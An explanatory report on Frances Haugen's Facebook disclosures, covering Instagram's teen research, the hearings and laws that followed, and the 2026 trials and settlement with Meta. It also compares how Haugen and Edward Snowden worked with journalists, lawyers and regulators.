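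Facebook said it was already phasing out the full exemptions. But it had told its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, that XCheck affected only a small number of decisions. After the story, the board investigated and reported in December 2022 that Meta took more than five days on average to decide on a post by a user on the XCheck list. Meta accepted most of the board's 32 recommendations in full or in part. Haugen deserves much of the credit, since the board had asked about the program before and received a misleading answer.

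Other documents dealt with a change to the News Feed in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented it as good for users' well-being, but staff were also worried that people were commenting and posting less. The new formula scored each post by the responses Facebook's software predicted it would get. A like was worth one point, a simple reshare or an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how closely the people involved knew one another. Facebook's data scientists warned that the formula favoured posts that started arguments, because arguments produce a lot of comments. A Polish political party told the company that it had shifted its own posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative.

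The effect on voters is much less certain. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. But the experiment could not test the Polish party's complaint, because changing a few thousand people's feeds gives politicians no reason to post differently.

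The documents also showed how few resources Facebook put into moderation outside the United States and in languages other than English. According to one document, Facebook allotted 87% of the time it spent classifying misinformation to the United States, which had about a tenth of its daily users. Facebook said the figure left out its outside fact-checkers. In 2020, as Ethiopia slid into civil war, the company had no software for detecting hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, two of the country's main languages.

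### What "one in three" meant

The story that did Facebook the most damage, *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), appeared on 14 September. It quoted a slide on which Instagram's researchers had written, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

The figure came from a survey that the researchers shared with colleagues in November 2019. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, which the company released after the story, explains the method. Users aged 13 and over in six countries said whether they had experienced each of six "hard life moments", picked at random from a list of 22, in the past 30 days, on or off Instagram. People who said yes to at least one then answered follow-up questions about a single problem, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or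 had no effect. Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered that question about body image.

"One in three" therefore refers to girls who had recently had problems with body image, and fewer than 50 of them said Instagram made those problems worse. According to *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), 22% of the same girls said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5% said it made no difference. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points in either direction.

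Raychoudhury, then Facebook's head of research, was right that the figure did not describe all teenage girls and that asking people what caused a feeling cannot establish the cause. Her complaint that the *Journal* had obscured whom the figure described is weaker, because Wells and colleagues introduced the slide as a summary of research "about teen girls who experience the issues" and reported that most teenagers found the effects manageable. But the newspaper did not publish the slide, so readers could not see how many girls had given the opposite answer.

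Facebook's main counter-argument was that on 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. But these answers came from the same kind of small, unrepresentative groups as the findings of harm, so they are no more reliable.

A similar dispute arose over suicidal thoughts. Wells and colleagues reported that among teenagers who had such thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury answered that these teenagers made up about 1% of the 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers surveyed. Both figures are correct, but neither is reassuring, because about 22 million American teenagers were opening the app every day.

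Some of the leaked research was much larger. *Research on Instagram and Teens*, a summary published by the children's advocacy group Fairplay, describes a 2021 survey of 50,590 people in ten countries. Among teenage girls, 48% said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's, as did 33% of all respondents. This is solid evidence of a habit, but it doesn't measure how much harm the habit does. Outside scientists remain divided about the harm. In 2023 the US National Academies concluded that existing studies did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, though they accepted that some teenagers are harmed.

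The documents are better evidence of what executives knew. Staff cited the research in a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg. In March 2021, he told Congress that using social apps to connect with others could have mental-health benefits. That August, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, the senators who led the subcommittee on consumer protection, asked for the company's internal findings. Facebook replied with a six-page letter that contained none of its own studies.

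### Instagram Kids and the hearings

Facebook was planning a version of Instagram for children under 13, and opposition to it began months before Haugen's disclosure. EPIC's *Facebook Pauses Development of “Instagram Kids”* (2021) recounts that news of the project leaked in March 2021 and that advocacy groups and politicians asked the company to drop it. State attorneys general objected in May. In the *Journal*'s story of 14 September, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the project was still under way.

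Thirteen days later, Mosseri suspended Instagram Kids. In *Pausing “Instagram Kids” and Building Parental Supervision Tools* (Mosseri, 2021), he still called the product "the right thing to do" and promised to use the pause to win over parents and policymakers. Meta has never revived it. Six months of public objections had not changed the company's plans, so the documents were very probably the deciding factor, although they would have had less effect without the existing campaign.

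Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, defended the company before Blumenthal's subcommittee on 30 September. Haugen revealed her identity on *60 Minutes* on 3 October and appeared before the same senators two days later. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2021), the official record, lists 17 senators present, ten of them Republicans. Haugen testified that Facebook had repeatedly misled the public about what its research revealed, according to EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021). The company responded that she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision-making meeting with its top executives. Haugen had told the senators that she did not work on teenage safety, so the reliability of her testimony on that subject depended on the documents.

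Haugen gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in London on 25 October and to the European Parliament in Brussels on 8 November. She returned to Washington for a House hearing on 1 December, where her charges were broader than the teen research could support. She told the representatives in *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (2021) that Facebook's products harmed children, stoked division, threatened democracy and weakened national security.

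Meta added features for teenagers to Instagram. Reminders to take a break arrived in December 2021, though researchers had been testing them before the stories appeared, and parental supervision tools followed in March 2022. The largest change, Teen Accounts, came in September 2024. Instagram now makes under-18s' accounts private by default, limits who can message them, and silences notifications at night. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. When Teen Accounts launched, Meta was also facing lawsuits from most US states and a bill that had just passed the Senate, so Haugen's influence on the change was mostly indirect.

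Critics doubt that these features are very effective. In September 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, joined academics and campaign groups in publishing a report on tests of 47 Instagram safety tools. They judged 64% of the tools ineffective or no longer available. Meta said the report misrepresented its work.

### Laws already on the way

The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, nine months before the first story. Its draft already required the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, undergo outside audits and give researchers access to data. Haugen spoke in Brussels while members of the European Parliament were still amending it. The final Act, which negotiators agreed in April 2022, also makes those platforms report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. That rule wasn't in the original draft,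 and it matches one of Haugen's main complaints. But other critics had raised the same problem, and the EU would almost certainly have passed the Act without her.

Britain was working on its Online Safety Act before Haugen's disclosures, with ministers publishing their plan in April 2019 and a draft bill in May 2021. Haugen testified to the committee examining the draft, and the committee used her evidence to argue that the law should cover the design of platforms as well as individual posts. Parliament passed the Act in October 2023. By then, campaigners for the law had a more powerful case to cite, the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell in 2017. A coroner found in 2022 that material she had seen online about depression and self-harm had contributed to her death.

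California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act also followed an earlier model, a British code on children's data that took full effect on 2 September 2021, eleven days before the *Journal*'s first story. Legislators introduced the bill in February 2022, five months after that story, and passed it that summer. The Facebook documents probably made it easier to pass, but the law has had little practical effect, because a federal judge blocked it on free-speech grounds in September 2023 and again in March 2025.

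Haugen's greatest influence was on the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal and Blackburn wrote after their hearings and introduced in February 2022. The bill would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. House leaders did not bring that version to a vote, partly because opponents feared that regulators would use it against lawful speech. It lapsed when the session ended, and the sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025.

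### The states' investigation

A bipartisan group of state attorneys general announced an investigation on 18 November 2021. It followed newspaper reports, first in the *Journal*, that the company knew Instagram harmed teenagers (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Some of these officials had already opposed Instagram Kids, but the documents gave them a stronger legal argument, because consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive the public and the states could now compare executives' statements with the findings of the company's own researchers. In 2021 Meta signed an agreement that paused the states' deadlines for suing. Dozens of states sued in October 2023, most of them together in federal court and the rest separately.

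Lawsuits let each side demand the other's records, and the evidence soon went far beyond what Haugen had copied. *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) cites the "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive" research from the original leak, but also emails to Zuckerberg about problematic use, a message in which an employee called Instagram a drug, and a presentation from 2023, two years after Haugen left. In the order, issued on 29 June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the case for Meta without a trial. She also indicated that the states could show jurors internal documents, according to Daily Journal's *Meta loses bid to exclude internal evidence before August trial* (2026).

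Some of the statements that the states called deceptive came from Senate hearings in 2021, which were prompted by the *Journal*'s stories on Haugen's disclosure. In reply to senators' questions, Davis said she disagreed with calling the company's products addictive, and Mosseri said he did not believe the research suggested they were. Meta argued, among other defences, that the law protects what companies tell legislators.

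Haugen became less important as the social media addiction case against Meta went on. Yuan (2025) reports in *US judge questions Meta whistleblower's relevance in social media addiction case* that when Meta sought evidence about her for its defence, the judge doubted that it was relevant.

### The 2026 trials

Individual families had also sued, and the first of their cases to reach a verdict was in Los Angeles. On 25 March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for the depression and anxiety of a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that half of the $6 million was punitive damages and that Meta was responsible for 70%. Because a federal law, Section 230, generally shields internet companies from liability for what users post, Kaley's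 lawyers challenged the design of the apps, including endless scrolling, constant notifications and beauty filters.

Internal documents were central to the plaintiff's case. In one, Meta employees wrote that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. The companies pointed to records of abuse at home and said her therapist's notes didn't mention social media. Jurors had to find only that her compulsive use of the apps was a substantial factor in her illness, not that the apps were its only cause. The verdict served as a test for about 2,000 similar lawsuits.

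A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. The case dealt largely with sexual exploitation, which was not a main subject of Haugen's documents, and relied partly on investigators who had posed as children online. But jurors also saw many internal messages and reports and heard from former employees who had become whistleblowers, according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. Béjar was one of them, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In August the judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to improve its age checks and make its apps less addictive, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

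The trial of the first four states' claims in the federal case opened in Oakland on 18 August, and Meta settled eight days later, before Zuckerberg could testify. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) sets out the terms, which needed the court's approval. Meta would pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, which, if spread evenly, is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue each year. Users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent could lift. An independent auditor would check compliance and could take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Because Meta settled, the jury never decided whether the company had deceived the public.

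The settlement also bans Meta from showing under-18s how many likes a post has received. Haugen's documents give some reason to doubt that this will help. Teenagers had told Facebook's researchers that like counts made them anxious, but when the company hid the counts in a trial called Project Daisy, staff saw no change in overall well-being. Wells and colleagues reported that executives recommended offering the option to hide likes anyway, because the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared.

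Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). The largest award against Meta in 2026 came in a separate case about privacy and content moderation. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that a judge ordered Meta to pay the state that amount in October. The jury had found 26 wilful lies, some of them about Facebook's inquiry into outside apps after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Christopher Wylie and others made that scandal public in 2018, three years before Haugen's disclosure.

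### What happened to the SEC complaints?

Before Haugen went public, her lawyers had filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, whose rules give some protection to people who report securities violations. They filed more in early 2022, about misinformation on climate change and Covid-19. In each complaint, they compared internal documents with public statements to argue that Facebook had misled its investors. The argument was plausible because in 2019 the company had paid the SEC $100 million to settle charges that it had described misuse of users' data as a hypothetical risk when it knew it had already happened.

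The SEC has taken no public enforcement action. It does not normally reveal whether it is investigating a tip or has dropped one, so outsiders can't tell whether it rejected Haugen's argument or never pursued it. A case would now be harder to bring because the usual five-year limit on civil penalties has passed for statements Facebook made before the disclosure, although the SEC can sometimes recover profits from deliberate fraud for up to ten years. Investors also took the same argument to court. In November 2021, Ohio's attorney general sued Facebook on behalf of a state pension fund, claiming that the revelations had reduced the company's value by more than $100 billion.

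### Béjar and the virtual-reality researchers

Arturo Béjar led user safety work at Facebook until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram. He thought the company was measuring the wrong thing. It publicly reported how often users saw posts that broke its rules, which made most problems look very rare. Béjar's team instead asked users what had happened to them. About 13% of respondents aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. Many of those advances would not have broken any written rule, so the company's usual figures missed them.

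Béjar emailed these findings to Zuckerberg and other executives on 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified in the Senate. By his account, Zuckerberg never replied. Béjar took his evidence to the *Journal* and then to a Senate subcommittee in November 2023. Meta said it surveyed users to improve its products and had introduced many tools for teenagers.

Béjar can speak about decisions he saw and warnings he gave, which Haugen could not do for the teen research. In Oakland he told jurors that Meta had consistently put profit before safety. Meta had tried to keep him from testifying because he had deleted messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The judge allowed it but said she might tell jurors they could hold the deletions against his side, according to Daily Journal's *Whistleblower can testify at social media addiction trial despite deleted Signal messages*.

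In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to the Senate about the company's virtual-reality products. They were part of a group of current and former employees who had given Congress internal documents. They said Meta's lawyers had reviewed, altered and sometimes blocked research on children's safety. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. He said his superiors had ordered the researchers to delete their recording and notes of the claim.

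Meta called the allegations a few examples "stitched together" to support a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies by its virtual-reality division on social issues, including the safety and well-being of young people, since the start of 2022. It also said privacy law required it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. This requirement could explain why a recording was deleted, but not why staff should also remove an anonymous description of the problem.

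### Did exposure discourage research?

On the evening of Haugen's Senate testimony, Zuckerberg warned that if companies were attacked for studying their own effects, others would learn that it was safer not to. He had an interest in saying so, but the argument is worth taking seriously. TikTok and Snapchat escaped much of the criticism in 2021 partly because nobody had leaked comparable research from them. The later trials gave companies more reason to avoid such research, because lawyers used Meta's own studies to prove what it knew.

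The documents from 2025 are the best evidence that he was right about Meta. They show that about six weeks after Haugen's disclosures became public, the company changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children, harassment and politics. Staff were advised to involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege might keep the work out of court, and to avoid words such as "illegal" when describing their findings. Facebook had also restricted access to some internal discussion groups in October 2021, so fewer employees could read the research that remained.

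But Meta kept studying teenagers. The 2023 presentation in the court order drew on a survey in which 56% of teenage Instagram users said they found it difficult to manage their time on social media, a finding as awkward for Meta as most of those Haugen leaked. The figure of nearly 180 studies also suggests that the research continued, though we can't tell much from it about how freely the researchers could choose their questions or report the answers.

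Researchers inside the company faced pressure before Haugen's disclosures. A former Instagram researcher told Wells and colleagues that the team stood "directly between people and their bonuses". Court filings made public in November 2025 describe Project Mercury, a 2020 experiment by Meta and the research firm Nielsen in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness afterwards. Meta ended the project and did not publish the results. It says the method was flawed because participants' existing beliefs about Facebook could have shaped their answers.

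After 2021, Meta's research on sensitive subjects became more guarded and harder for colleagues to find. Nobody outside the company can show that there was less of it, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than Zuckerberg's. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess their risks to children every year, so they can't avoid the question by not studying it, but their lawyers can still influence how the researchers write up the answer.

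## How did Snowden and Haugen work with journalists and lawyers?

Snowden and Haugen both chose reporters they trusted, gave them far more material than any newspaper could print, and let editors decide which stories to run. Their other arrangements had little in common. Snowden went to the press without a lawyer and named himself four days after the first article. Haugen had free legal help and, later, a public-relations firm. She also had complaints on file with the SEC, and Congress had redacted copies of her documents. She kept control of the documents, so she could offer them to other newsrooms once the *Wall Street Journal*'s exclusive no longer suited her.

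### Snowden's approaches to three journalists

On 1 December 2012, Glenn Greenwald, a former lawyer who wrote a *Guardian* column from Brazil, received an email from someone calling himself Cincinnatus, as Greenwald recounts in *Glenn Greenwald: How I Met Edward Snowden*. The sender had documents to share but wanted to communicate securely first. According to Press Gazette, Cincinnatus sent instructions and then a video, and Greenwald ignored both.

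In January 2013 Snowden wrote to Laura Poitras, a documentary film-maker already working on surveillance. In *The Secret Breakers*, Maass quotes her telling him that he was either taking huge risks, trying to entrap her, or crazy. His answers only partly reassured her, and for months she did not know his name or his agency. She consulted Barton Gellman, a national-security reporter who had long worked for the *Washington Post*, and later put him in touch with Snowden.

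Gellman told Michigan Public that Snowden expected the *Post* to be too timid to publish. Snowden avoided the *New York Times* because it had held back its story on warrantless wiretapping for more than a year at the government's request. According to Gellman, Snowden asked the *Post* in May 2013 to guarantee that it would publish all 41 slides of a presentation on PRISM within 72 hours. He also wanted the paper to print a code that he could later use to prove to a foreign embassy that he was the source. Gellman refused to promise what the paper would publish or when.

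Greenwald, who soon had the same slides, told HuffPost that Snowden had turned to him because the *Post* "dragged its feet for so long", and that it was false to say Snowden had gone to the *Post* first. Snowden did write to Greenwald first, though without giving a name or any documents. Greenwald also said that Snowden never made demands about how to publish. That may be true of their dealings, but it doesn't fit what Snowden had asked of Gellman. Gellman's refusal helped establish the principle that journalists would choose what to print, which Snowden has defended ever since.

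### From Hong Kong to publication

Greenwald and Poitras flew to Hong Kong with Ewen MacAskill, an experienced *Guardian* reporter. According to *Cryptic Overtures and a Clandestine Meeting Gave Birth to a Blockbuster Story* (Savage and Mazzetti, 2013), the source's instructions were to go to a quiet corner of a hotel, ask loudly for directions, and look for a man with a Rubik's Cube. MacAskill's job was to find out whether the source was genuine. In *Edward Snowden, whistleblowing and the meaning of trust* (MacAskill, 2017), he recalls packing one spare set of clothes because he expected to spend two days checking an unlikely story.

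They met Snowden on 3 June and questioned him at length about his life and career. MacAskill told his editors that he believed him. Janine Gibson, who edited the *Guardian*'s American edition, contacted the White House about the phone-records article and listened to senior officials' objections before publishing it on the evening of 5 June. The *Post* also asked officials about possible harm before publishing its PRISM story the next day, and at first printed only four of the 41 slides. The *Guardian* also held back dozens of them.

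Snowden had planned from the start to reveal his identity. He wanted to explain his actions before officials did, and he hoped that investigators would then leave his colleagues alone. Gulf News' *The first rendezvous in Kowloon* quotes a note he had sent Poitras: "This is who I am. This is what they will say about me." The *Guardian* released a video interview with him on 9 June. Hong Kong lawyers took his case only after the video's release, when the US government was already preparing charges.

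Several journalists and newsrooms held parts of Snowden's archive. Greenwald and Poitras had the fullest sets, Gellman had a large one, and the *Guardian* in London had tens of thousands of files from GCHQ. Poitras worked with *Der Spiegel* in Germany, and Greenwald with newspapers in Brazil, France and several other countries. This made the material almost impossible to suppress, but it also left no single editor to set the standard for what was safe to publish.

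### Government pressure on the *Guardian*

American courts almost never stop a newspaper from publishing a story, but Britain has no First Amendment, as Columbia Journalism Review points out, so the *Guardian* faced a real risk of an injunction. Jeremy Heywood, the country's most senior civil servant, told the editor, Alan Rusbridger, to stop publishing articles based on the leak. He warned, "We can do this nicely or we can go to law," according to Poynter's *Watch The Guardian destroy hard drives with Snowden files* (2014).

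Rusbridger explained that other copies existed in Brazil and the United States, but the government still wanted the London files returned or destroyed. On 20 July 2013 three *Guardian* employees, Paul Johnson, Sheila Fitzsimons and David Blishen, destroyed the computers with drills and angle grinders in the newspaper's basement while two GCHQ technicians watched. According to Statewatch's *why the Guardian in London destroyed hard drives of leaked files*, the editors agreed to the destruction because a court case could have stopped their reporting. Rusbridger called the exercise a "peculiarly pointless piece of symbolism", according to DW's *Muzzling the press*.

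British pressure probably had the opposite effect to the one ministers wanted. The *Guardian* moved most of its work on the documents to New York, and gave copies of GCHQ files to the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and to the *New York Times*, a newspaper Snowden had deliberately avoided. American publishers could then carry on whatever a British judge decided, as the *Guardian* intended.

The three organisations published the Bullrun encryption story together that September. American intelligence officials had asked the *Times* and ProPublica not to run it, because foreign targets might change how they communicated. The editors removed some details but still published the story. In December Rusbridger told a parliamentary committee that his paper had consulted officials more than 100 times and had published 26 of roughly 58,000 documents.

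On 18 August 2013 police at Heathrow airport detained David Miranda, Greenwald's partner, for nine hours, nearly the maximum the law then allowed. They used Schedule 7 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which lets officers question travellers without suspecting them of anything. Miranda was carrying encrypted files from Poitras in Berlin to Greenwald in Rio de Janeiro, and the *Guardian* had paid for his flights. Police kept his equipment. The High Court ruled in 2014 that they had acted lawfully. In January 2016 the Court of Appeal agreed that the stop was lawful, but declared the power incompatible with the right to free expression because the law lacked adequate safeguards for journalistic material.

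### Haugen's months with the *Wall Street Journal*

Around the 2020 election, Jeff Horwitz, who covered Facebook for the *Journal*, sent LinkedIn messages to dozens of the company's employees. Stelter (2021), in *How a LinkedIn message paved the way for ‘The Facebook Files’*, reports that nobody replied for a month. In December, Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity, the team that worked on risks to elections, and Haugen, a member of the team, contacted Horwitz the same day. They met on a hiking trail in Oakland. She had read his reporting on Facebook's role in India and found him less sensationalist than other reporters she could have chosen.

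Haugen and the Wall Street Journal reporter Jeff Horwitz stayed in contact for about five months while she was still at Facebook, though she sometimes went silent for long stretches. In a conversation with Haugen transcribed in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022), Horwitz says he could never tell her to do a particular thing or promise that she would be all right. The rule against telling a source what to do has a legal as well as an ethical purpose. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, partly because he had played no part in recording it.

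But that line is hard to keep in practice. When Haugen learned in spring 2021 that company rules would force her to leave either Puerto Rico or her job, Horwitz flew out and stayed longer than he had planned. She says his questions in those last weeks showed her what the public would most need to know. Horwitz says he did not ask her to take documents, but he admits he was pushing her. His influence probably made the collection more useful to outsiders, who would not have known which of the company's many problems mattered most. It also means the documents were not a neutral sample of Facebook's research.

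Haugen left in May expecting the first story within about six weeks, but the *Journal* took four months. It then published 11 major articles. She had allowed the newspaper to publish the documents in full, but it chose not to.

### Lawyers, the SEC and Congress

A mutual acquaintance referred Haugen to Whistleblower Aid, a support organisation that John Tye, a former State Department official, had launched in 2017. It offers legal representation, physical security, mental-health services and media strategy at no cost, according to Martineau in *So You Wanna Be A Whistleblower?*. Tye first advised her to file with the SEC. In The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021), he explains that a complaint triggers legal protection from retaliation, and that the SEC was one of the agencies most likely to act. Haugen hesitated because she did not want to be the company's adversary.

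The complaints, which called her only "our anonymous client", went to the SEC in September 2021, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower*. The *Journal*'s first article said that someone seeking whistleblower protection had already given some of the documents to the SEC and Congress. So officials had at least some of the documents before the public did, but Horwitz had been working from them for months by then.

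Tye's organisation also hired a team to redact the documents before sending them to Congress. Fortune (2021) reported that the attorneys general of California, Vermont, Tennessee, Massachusetts and Nebraska also received some of them. All five offices helped lead the investigation that the states announced that November. By early October, Whistleblower Aid had spent well over a quarter of a million dollars on the case, most of it before the public knew about the case and could donate.

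Haugen wanted to stay anonymous at first and didn't fully decide against it until August. Tye recalls telling her that she could not be a public voice on policy without a name. She remembers a blunter argument, that Facebook would work out who she was as soon as the *Journal* asked it for comment, and would then introduce her to the public on its own terms. Her *60 Minutes* interview, 20 days after the first article and two days before her Senate testimony, let her introduce herself instead.

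The plan went less smoothly than it appeared to. Haugen had her first media training only five days before filming *60 Minutes*. The program also published her SEC complaints, which CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* acknowledges came from a congressional source. Haugen says she never gave permission for this. The complaints covered subjects that Horwitz was still preparing to report, so less detailed stories by other writers appeared first. She told him that the process had come close to disaster, and that Whistleblower Aid, though valuable for national-security cases, was not necessarily the right fit for her. She had no experience with such firms and so had been unable to compare them.

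*The Power of One*, a review of Haugen's memoir in Australian Book Review, attributes her success and relatively safe exit to the lawyers, advisers, journalists and politicians around her. Haugen's complaints suggest that having many helpers also created confusion about who was in charge.

### A consortium of rivals

On 7 October a communications firm founded by Bill Burton, a former aide to President Obama, invited Horwitz and two of his editors to a video call. Reporters from competing news organisations were also on the call. Haugen offered them redacted copies of the documents under an embargo and let the group decide when they could publish. Deccan Herald's *Inside the big Facebook leak*, a reprint of Ben Smith's column in the *New York Times*, reports that one of the *Journal* editors called the situation "a little awkward". The *Journal* team left before the call ended.

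Haugen wanted more news organisations to have the documents because she thought the *Journal* had written too little about countries where English is not the main language. She had always wanted an international group to work alongside it, but a medical emergency in her family that July had delayed those plans. Her press advisers also warned that news organisations without the documents would resent being left out and focus their coverage on her instead.

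Seventeen American outlets took part, alongside a separate European group. They named their Slack channel "Apparently we're a consortium now". The Associated Press handled much of the coordination, as it describes in *AP leads Facebook Papers consortium*. Members agreed to publish on the morning of Monday 25 October to give everyone time to read the files and Facebook time to respond, according to The Columbian's *Just what are the Facebook Papers, anyway?*.

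The embargo lasted until Friday night. A *New York Times* reporter told the group that his paper was about to publish a story based on documents it had obtained before the consortium formed, which the rules allowed. NBC News then broke the embargo, and others followed. The next day Facebook's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, told staff to "steel ourselves for more bad headlines", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2021).

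The consortium only partly served Haugen's first purpose. Gizmodo's *We're making the Facebook Papers public. Here's why and how* (2021) estimates that about 300 journalists gained access, most of them Western. When The Information, a technology publication, asked to join, one participant told it that the group was taking no new members. The *Guardian*, which had shared a Pulitzer Prize for the Snowden stories, was not included either.

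### Who paid for the campaign?

Politico reported in October 2021 that Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay, was supporting the operation around Haugen. The Week's *The founder of eBay is reportedly helping Frances Haugen take on Facebook* summarises the report: his foundation had given Whistleblower Aid $150,000 the year before, and Luminate, another of his organisations, was handling her press and government relations in Europe. Donors including Omidyar's groups also paid Burton's firm. Haugen said she personally took help from these groups only for travel and similar expenses, and otherwise lived on her own money, including gains from cryptocurrency.

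The *Journal*'s conservative editorial page, which is separate from its newsroom, pointed to Burton's role and accused Haugen of seeking to censor political speech. Greenwald was harsher in *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal* (2021), calling the campaign a scam and arguing that a billionaire's politics eventually dominate any project that depends on his money. Omidyar had also funded The Intercept, the news site Greenwald co-founded in 2013 to continue the Snowden reporting. Greenwald says Omidyar never interfered with it in eight years, but he believes that editors learned to please their funder without being told.

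The timing counts against the strongest version of this criticism. Haugen approached Horwitz in December 2020 and left Facebook with the documents in May 2021. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who volunteered as her lawyer, says he brought in Burton in September, after the *Journal* started its reporting. Horwitz says he saw no evidence that anyone else was behind her. Omidyar's money therefore can't explain what Facebook's researchers wrote, but it may well have affected how widely her policy proposals spread. Her team would have done better to announce the funding than to let Politico find it.

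### Who controlled the documents?

Snowden says he kept no copies after Hong Kong. If so, he could not withdraw the material or choose new recipients, and he could influence the coverage only by persuasion. Haugen could still decide who received her documents a month after the *Journal* began publishing. Gerard Ryle, who runs the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, told Smith that "you can't afford to have the source dictate the story". Haugen came close to doing that when she chose the members of the group, but she let them set the embargo, and Smith found little sign that she controlled what they wrote.

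This difference determined who redacted the documents. In Snowden's case, each newsroom decided what to remove, often after hearing from officials, and the quality of the redactions varied. In January 2014, the *New York Times* posted a file in which readers could recover blacked-out text, including an NSA employee's name. Haugen's lawyers removed the names of users and junior employees before the documents reached Congress or the consortium, so 17 newsrooms did not have to make the same decisions separately. But reporters had to trust that her lawyers had removed only what they said they had.

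Researchers had to wait in both cases. More than seven weeks after the *Journal*'s first story, CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, complained in *Academic researchers need access to the Facebook Papers* that journalists and officials had the documents while scholars did not. Gizmodo began publishing them in April 2022, with independent experts checking for private information. Harvard had received a copy anonymously in November 2021, and in October 2023 it opened a searchable archive of more than 800 documents to anyone who registers, according to GIJN.

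Most of Snowden's documents remain unpublished. The Intercept invited other newsrooms to work with its copy in 2016, but its parent company closed the archive in 2019, citing other priorities. The material was far more sensitive than Haugen's, which justifies some of this secrecy, but historians now depend on choices that a few editors made.

### Does exclusivity buy depth at the cost of scrutiny?

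Because the *Journal* had an exclusive, Horwitz's team could spend four months on the material. He could phone former employees and tell them he had already read their work, which made many of them willing to talk despite their NDAs. The consortium had barely two weeks before its embargo collapsed.

Withholding the slide behind "one in three" also limited scrutiny, at least for a while, because neither rival reporters nor readers could check it. Exclusivity did not require this, since a newspaper can keep a story to itself for months and still publish the evidence alongside it.

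The PRISM stories show that competition between newspapers doesn't guarantee accuracy. The *Guardian* and the *Post* had the same slides and published on the same day, and both reported that the NSA had direct access to the companies' servers. Each knew that the other might publish first, which left less time to work out what an ambiguous slide meant. The Panama Papers are a better model. Hundreds of journalists shared a secure server, read each other's drafts and worked for about a year before publishing together. Because nobody gained by publishing early, they could report in depth and check each other's work. This arrangement needs a coordinator whom all the newsrooms trust, and the consortium that Haugen's advisers assembled in a few days had no coordinator with that authority over its members.

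### Did filing with the SEC first make the press disclosure safer?

The law clearly protected the SEC filing itself. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting to the SEC, and Tye says Facebook's agreement with Haugen included this exception. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main federal law on SEC whistleblowers, protects only those who report to the SEC, so it would not have protected Haugen if she had gone only to the *Journal*.

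It is much less clear whether this protection covered what she gave Horwitz. Gregory Keating, a lawyer who represents employers, told NPR that Facebook could accept her going to the government and still sue her for going to the press (*Facebook whistleblower isn't protected from possible company retaliation, experts say*, 2021). In the closest precedent, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled in 2011 against two auditors whom Boeing had dismissed after they spoke to a Seattle newspaper. Judge Silverman wrote in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company* that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an older law on corporate fraud, protects reports to regulators, Congress and supervisors, and that "leaks to the media are not protected".

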